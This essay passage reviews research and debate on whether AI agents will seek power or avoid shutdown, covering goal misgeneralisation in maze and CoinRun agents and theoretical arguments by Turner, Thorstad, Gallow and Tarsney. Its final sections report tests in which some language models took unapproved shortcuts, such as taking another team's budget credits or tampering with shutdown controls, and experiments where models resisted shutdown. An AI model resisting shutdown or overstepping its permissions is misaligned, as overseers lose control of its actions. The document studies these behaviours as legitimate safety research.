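The evidence comes from work on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere.

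Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, examined one of these networks more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During its training, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5×5 region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in about 71%. A simple statistical model that used only three distances, such as the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese, predicted the outcome 82% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was nearby.

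The team also found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. Changing a single number in one of those channels, out of 32,768 at that layer, often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze. This did not work for every location, and moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so the network probably had other cheese-tracking circuits that the team had not found.

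Turner used this network to argue against Krakovna and Kramar in the discussion of their paper. The training-compatible set includes reward functions that match the cheese reward in every training maze but reward only the bottom-left square in new mazes. Nearly all functions in the set are similarly arbitrary, and few would send the mouse to the cheese or to the top right. If every function in the set were equally likely, the cheese would be the mouse's favourite square about 1% of the time in a new maze with 100 open squares. Turner instead hypothesised that networks come to pursue obvious correlates of past reward. Before seeing the results, he had predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right region and look for cheese more strongly once there.

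The AI researcher Daniel Filan replied that the proof depends only on an agent's behaviour, so Turner was asking for more structure inside the network than it requires. An agent can act as if it were maximising a reward function without containing a component that computes one, just as momentum is conserved whatever labels people give the objects. Turner had pointed to the CoinRun experiment, where Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of the same system had learned different things. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of a level. The actor, which chooses the moves, went straight through that wall on all 114 occasions when the researchers made it permeable. On Filan's view this doesn't matter, because the actor's behaviour can fit some reward function even if it isn't the critic's.

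Filan is right about what the proof needs, but this does not justify assuming an even draw. Turner answered that one can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact, and that the assumption should be judged by how well it predicts behaviour in advance. That assumption gave the observed behaviour almost no probability.

Krakovna agreed that the set of goals consistent with training does not predict how a network will generalise, but claimed that one can still predict power-seeking without knowing the goal. She also thought the argument would still hold if a network learned several goals and followed different ones in different situations. She complained that Turner's talk of "motivations" was too vague to test against hers.

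Her main point is logically sound, since a forecaster can be wrong about which horse will win and right that some horse will. But her prediction about shutdown relies on the same even draw of goals that failed in the maze, and an uneven draw could raise or lower the share of goals that give a reason to avoid shutdown. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants the corner would both have reason to avoid an off switch on the way, but we know this from what reaching the cheese or the corner requires, not from the number of alternative goals. None of these mazes had an off switch, so the experiment discredits the assumption of an even draw without testing the prediction about shutdown.

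Turner accepted that power-seeking follows from the paper's assumptions but denied that they were realistic. He still expected instrumental convergence from agentic systems, even ones with many context-dependent drives, but he thought the paper offered no valid argument for it.

### Moving the coin

Krakovna and Kramar illustrate their set of training-compatible goals with CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar describe two kinds of compatible goal, reaching the coin and reaching the end, but their definition also includes goals that favour any other spot in unfamiliar levels. The two they describe are the ones that seem natural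 to people and that neural networks apparently tend to learn.

The effect of varying the coin's position during training is even harder to reconcile with an even draw. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it in new levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Under an even draw, extra training levels would fix the agent's behaviour in those levels but leave it as arbitrary as before in all others. Instead, these small changes to training improved the agents' behaviour in levels they had never seen.

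The 2% figure is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal called for different behaviour. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, such levels had to make up about 10% of ordinary training before the mouse reliably went for the cheese. When the substitute was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough. The team also tried methods that keep returning the agent to levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods find and repeat the levels that distinguish the two goals, and in the corner maze all of them worked with 1%. They did worse in a more complex game with keys and chests when the estimates of the best possible score were poor.

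Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if revealing levels are rare enough, an agent can pursue the substitute and still be close to optimal in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also contains a general lemma that training may lead to the wrong goal when the environment is ambiguous between goals. Both results show that training permits the bad outcome, but neither assigns it a probability. Krakovna and Kramar wanted a probability, so they used the even draw to get one.

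A better way to get one is to measure which goals agents actually learn. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. The agents chose fairly consistently, even though training had never required a choice between two objects. A single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would usually pick in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and agents already attracted to one feature were slower to value new ones.

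They then extended the data to 298 agents and built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It did better than assigning equal probability to every outcome, and when fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. The details may not carry over to other systems. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite bias in a similar maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young used one type of network and one learning algorithm, with a single training run for each agent. But even in these small mazes, the agents' goals in new situations depended on what they had learned to pursue before, and an even draw leaves out that dependence.

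## Can power-seeking be predicted without treating goals as interchangeable?

A shuffle swaps rewards between states, so its effect depends on what the modeller counts as a state. Merging A, B and C removed the majority in favour of staying on. Dividing outcomes more finely can also remove that majority, or reverse it.

### Which outcomes count as different

A forum reader raised this objection with Turner, using the example of a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. Suppose an agent has two actions at each step, and one of them shuts it down if taken at the start. Normally everything after shutdown is a single state. But if a log keeps recording a choice at every step even after shutdown, ten steps produce 1,024 different histories. Of these, 512 begin with shutdown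 and the other 512 begin with staying on, so equally many shuffles favour each choice, even though the log doesn't change what the agent can do in the world.

Turner accepted the mathematics but thought the log was unnatural, because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been blown up. He also pointed out that a goal defined over logs can reward any sequence of actions, such as circling the Pac-Man maze anticlockwise. The original tendency returns among goals that ignore the log. The reader answered that a complete description of a world with deterministic, reversible laws already contains a record of its past, so nobody needs to add one. The reader suggested weighting each goal by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it.

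Turner's general answer, in *MDPs are not subjective*, is that the formats of an agent's observations and actions, together with how the environment works, determine the states and the moves between them. The claim that hitting the red ghost leads to five googolplex different game-over states is therefore a claim about the agent's inputs, and it is false for an agent that sees the ordinary Pac-Man screen. Turner concedes that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

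This does fix a model for any given agent, but in some of these models agents don't seek power. In the debate about logs, Turner agreed that a chatbot has no instrumentally convergent goals if its states are just transcripts and nothing can end the conversation. The transcript is already a log of the chatbot's actions.

His answer also helps less when $R$ represents a learned goal instead of a reward function the modeller chose, because the agent's inputs show only which outcomes its goal could distinguish, not which ones it does. For example, a robot's camera can distinguish millions of images of a tidy room, but a robot that wants the room tidy may value them all equally.

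Thorstad exploits this gap with a case he calls Dreamland. He starts with an agent that can enter either of two small rooms or shut down, then replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the 2021 theorem most goals favour Dreamland at least as much as either room. Dreamland's states could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

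If this conclusion is right, offering agents a Dreamland is an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. The more natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them alike, but this means giving up the method of counting shuffles. Suppose 97 permanent dreams replace Off in the earlier example, alongside A, B and C. A patient agent's favourite outcome is then a dream under 97% of shuffles. If the agent values all dreams equally, Dreamland is effectively one outcome, and the favourite is A, B or C under three quarters of shuffles, as before. The same reasoning could merge A, B and C if the agent doesn't care about the differences between them. Choosing the right count therefore requires already knowing something about the agent's goals.

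### What swapped values reveal about an agent

Thorstad's broader complaint is that swapped values are "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on the values it has. In the version with two rooms and a single shutdown state, he imagines an agent that assigns these values to the eight states:

$$(3,\;0,\;0,\;2,\;2,\;0,\;1,\;1).$$

The 3 is assigned to shutdown, the next 0 to the starting state, the following three numbers to the left room, and the last three to the right room. This agent shuts down, but swapping the 3 with the final 1 would send it to the right room, and swapping the 3 with the first 2 would send it to the left room. There are 1,680 distinct ways to arrange these eight numbers, and a very patient agent strictly prefers shutdown in 321 of them, or 19%.

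Thorstad uses himself as an example to answer the reply that the agent might easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he does not think that different parents or a different upbringing could easily have given him the swapped values. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 arrangements favour a crime, the same majority as for staying on in the earlier example, but he is no more likely to become a criminal than before.

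This is a good argument against using the number of bad options as a measure of risk. Thorstad goes further and suggests that a superintelligent agent could reliably learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data and capacity for moral learning are imperfect. That assumes training conveys the intended values well enough, which people worried about misaligned AI dispute. He supports the assumption by pointing to language models' moral understanding. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that it can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do when pursuing a goal over a long period.

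A system can also cause trouble without anything like reversed values. The mouse that learned to go to the corner had learned to pursue something that usually accompanied the cheese, not swapped the values of cheese and corner. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. He might be right, but the example of the old lady cannot settle the question, because his confidence in his own values rests on much experience with how people turn out.

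### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption Thorstad rejects and asks how much follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. He sets aside the possibility that training an agent for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task.

Sia's desires assign a number to every possible world, meaning every way things might turn out. A possible world includes which act Sia chose, so Sia can care about that too. Gallow assumes that each number has the same expected value, is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and is independent of the others. For some results he also assumes that every number comes from the same normal distribution. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by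 the probabilities of the worlds.

In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, the odds can become uneven. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of world $W$ if Sia performs act $A$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the number for each world. The expected utility of $A$ then has standard deviation

$$\sigma_A=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

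The expected value of an act certain to produce one world has standard deviation $\sigma$. For an act equally likely to produce any of four worlds, the standard deviation is only $\sigma/2$, because high and low values partly cancel. The more predictable act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst option. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, this bias gives the acts about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being best.

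He finds two more biases when decisions come in sequence. One favours acts that leave more choices for later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, and all five values come from the same distribution, today's prize is best only a fifth of the time. The other favours keeping present desires. Suppose new desires would certainly lead Sia to choose $a$, while its present desires would leave it free to choose $a$ or $b$. Keeping them offers the better of two random draws against a single draw, and so wins two times in three. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper, argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals at all.)

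None of these biases amounts to a drive to disempower people. Attacking humanity might leave a great deal to chance, since people could respond unpredictably. A world without people might also offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents give it decisions to make. Gallow describes a case in which the preference for later choices works against survival. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, a Sia that picks a complete plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play, because more of the available plans begin with playing. The desire to keep its present desires might lead Sia to resist shutdown by people who want to change them, but those people might be useful to it in other ways.

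A critic objected that an equal chance between any two complete plans proves little, because almost all the best plans might still begin with the same step, such as improving technology. Gallow replied that such a step is favored if it opens up more plans and disfavored if it makes the future less predictable, and that he did not know which effect would be larger. He also asked critics of his random desires which probability distribution they would use instead. Another reader thought the independence assumption was badly wrong because agents usually value similar worlds similarly, which is the same problem Dreamland raised. The reader concluded that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training produces.

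### Power that serves almost any goal

The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* offers the best defence of the convergence thesis, partly because some of its results don't require counting shuffles. Tarsney's agents move through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events until they reach a final outcome. They maximise expected utility, and their utilities depend only on the final outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

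Tarsney distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. An agent with random utilities might be at least as likely to choose an option that offers more power as one that offers less (weak convergence), more likely to choose it (strict), or virtually certain to choose it (absolute). He proves strict convergence when one option offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more. Survival fits this description with some idealisation, because an agent that stays alive and does nothing can produce roughly the same future as its destruction would. He proves absolute convergence when an option extends the available lotteries in every direction, as money or computing power might.

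Suppose an agent without extra resources faces three outcomes, each with probability 1/3. With the resources, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0 and 0 raises its expected utility from 1/3 to 1/2. One that values them at 1, 1 and 0 goes from 2/3 to 3/4. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another gains from the resources, however unevenly training distributes goals. The argument therefore avoids Turner's objection to arbitrary counts and Thorstad's objection to swapped values.

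However, the example leaves out the risk of trying to get the resources. Suppose an attempt fails with probability $p$ and failure leads to the agent's worst outcome. The agent with one good outcome will try if $p$ is below 1/3, but the agent with only one bad outcome will try only if $p$ is below 1/9. If success would bring absolute power, the ability to produce any outcome with certainty, these limits rise to 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. The strongest part of Tarsney's case is his argument that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since they would have reason to sacrifice a lot for it. If many agents keep one another in check and seeking power is risky, the thesis may predict little.

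Outside these favourable cases, different goals call for different kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney uses this kind of example to show that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents will choose without information about their utilities.

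When neither option contains all the lotteries of the other, Tarsney's positive results require every assignment of utilities to be exactly as likely as any version that shuffles the same utilities among the outcomes, which is the even draw again. His strict results also require every region of the space of possible utilities to have some probability. Tarsney does not argue that training produces goals this way, and he says future agents might predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

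Even the results that don't assume goals are drawn evenly depend on how one divides outcomes. If an agent cares whether it got its resources by deceiving its developers, then "success by deception" and "success by honest work" are different outcomes, and the powerful option no longer includes everything the honest one offers. Tarsney accepts that a strong aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider such an aversion no more likely than an attraction to power. But developers train systems to respect limits on what they may do, so complete ignorance is the wrong starting point. How well that training works is an empirical question.

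An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept any topping another suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

### Goals inside a planning system

Turner's exchange with Ngo points to a kind of system for which these arguments would be more useful. Ngo illustrated his objection to optimal policies by noting that the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably have us born knowing an enormous amount. Turner compared his theorems to a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere, a simplified but reasonable place to start. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite mass and would swallow the hill it was supposed to roll down.

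Turner then argued, without assuming perfect optimality, that if people can see that most goals are better served by staying on, a superintelligent agent can see it too. He later thought the theorems might still apply to goals that were "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". An ontology here is the set of concepts a system uses to represent the world. A system with such goals would imagine possible futures in those concepts, score them and choose a plan based on the scores.

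Such a planner's own concepts determine which outcomes count as different, so researchers could in principle answer the question Dreamland raises by studying the system. Tarsney's results would also apply directly wherever one option contained all the possibilities of another. But we don't yet know whether training produces planners of this kind or what they value. The rule-followers in Ngo's hypothetical case, for example, would not be such planners.

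### Tests on language models

Behavioural tests can show whether language models take useful but forbidden steps, even if they cannot show exactly what the models value. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it could tamper with the controls that were about to shut down its machine. Each task had eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times.

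The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Telling the model that the task was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points.

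This last comparison is good evidence that usefulness affects what the models do, since permission was the same in both cases. But the researchers had given the models their tasks, so the experiment does not show that systems with different final goals converge on the same means. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. In 74 of the 83 cases where the record indicated that the model took a shortcut to complete its task, it had tried the official procedure first.

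Other tests had similar results. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports power-seeking in an average of 1.82% of system administration tasks. The method readily detected power-seeking when the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, so the low rate was probably not due to an insensitive test. In more dramatic experiments, models have resisted shutdown, but some of these experiments made a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that it is not yet possible to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario's design. None of these tests gives a model a real opportunity to gain the near-absolute power that matters most in Tarsney's argument.

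Measuring what reinforcement learning itself changes requires following the same model through training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) did this with saved versions of OLMo-3, an open language model. Its developers had first trained it on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, as in mathematics problems. The rate of instrumental behaviour was 25.0% before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% around step 200, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.53% at the start to 22.37% at the end.

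The final model may have learned different goals, or only different ways of responding to the test. Either way, instrumental behaviour in this case rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell, so comparing only the first and last versions would have missed the rise. The number of mathematically possible goals stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain either change.
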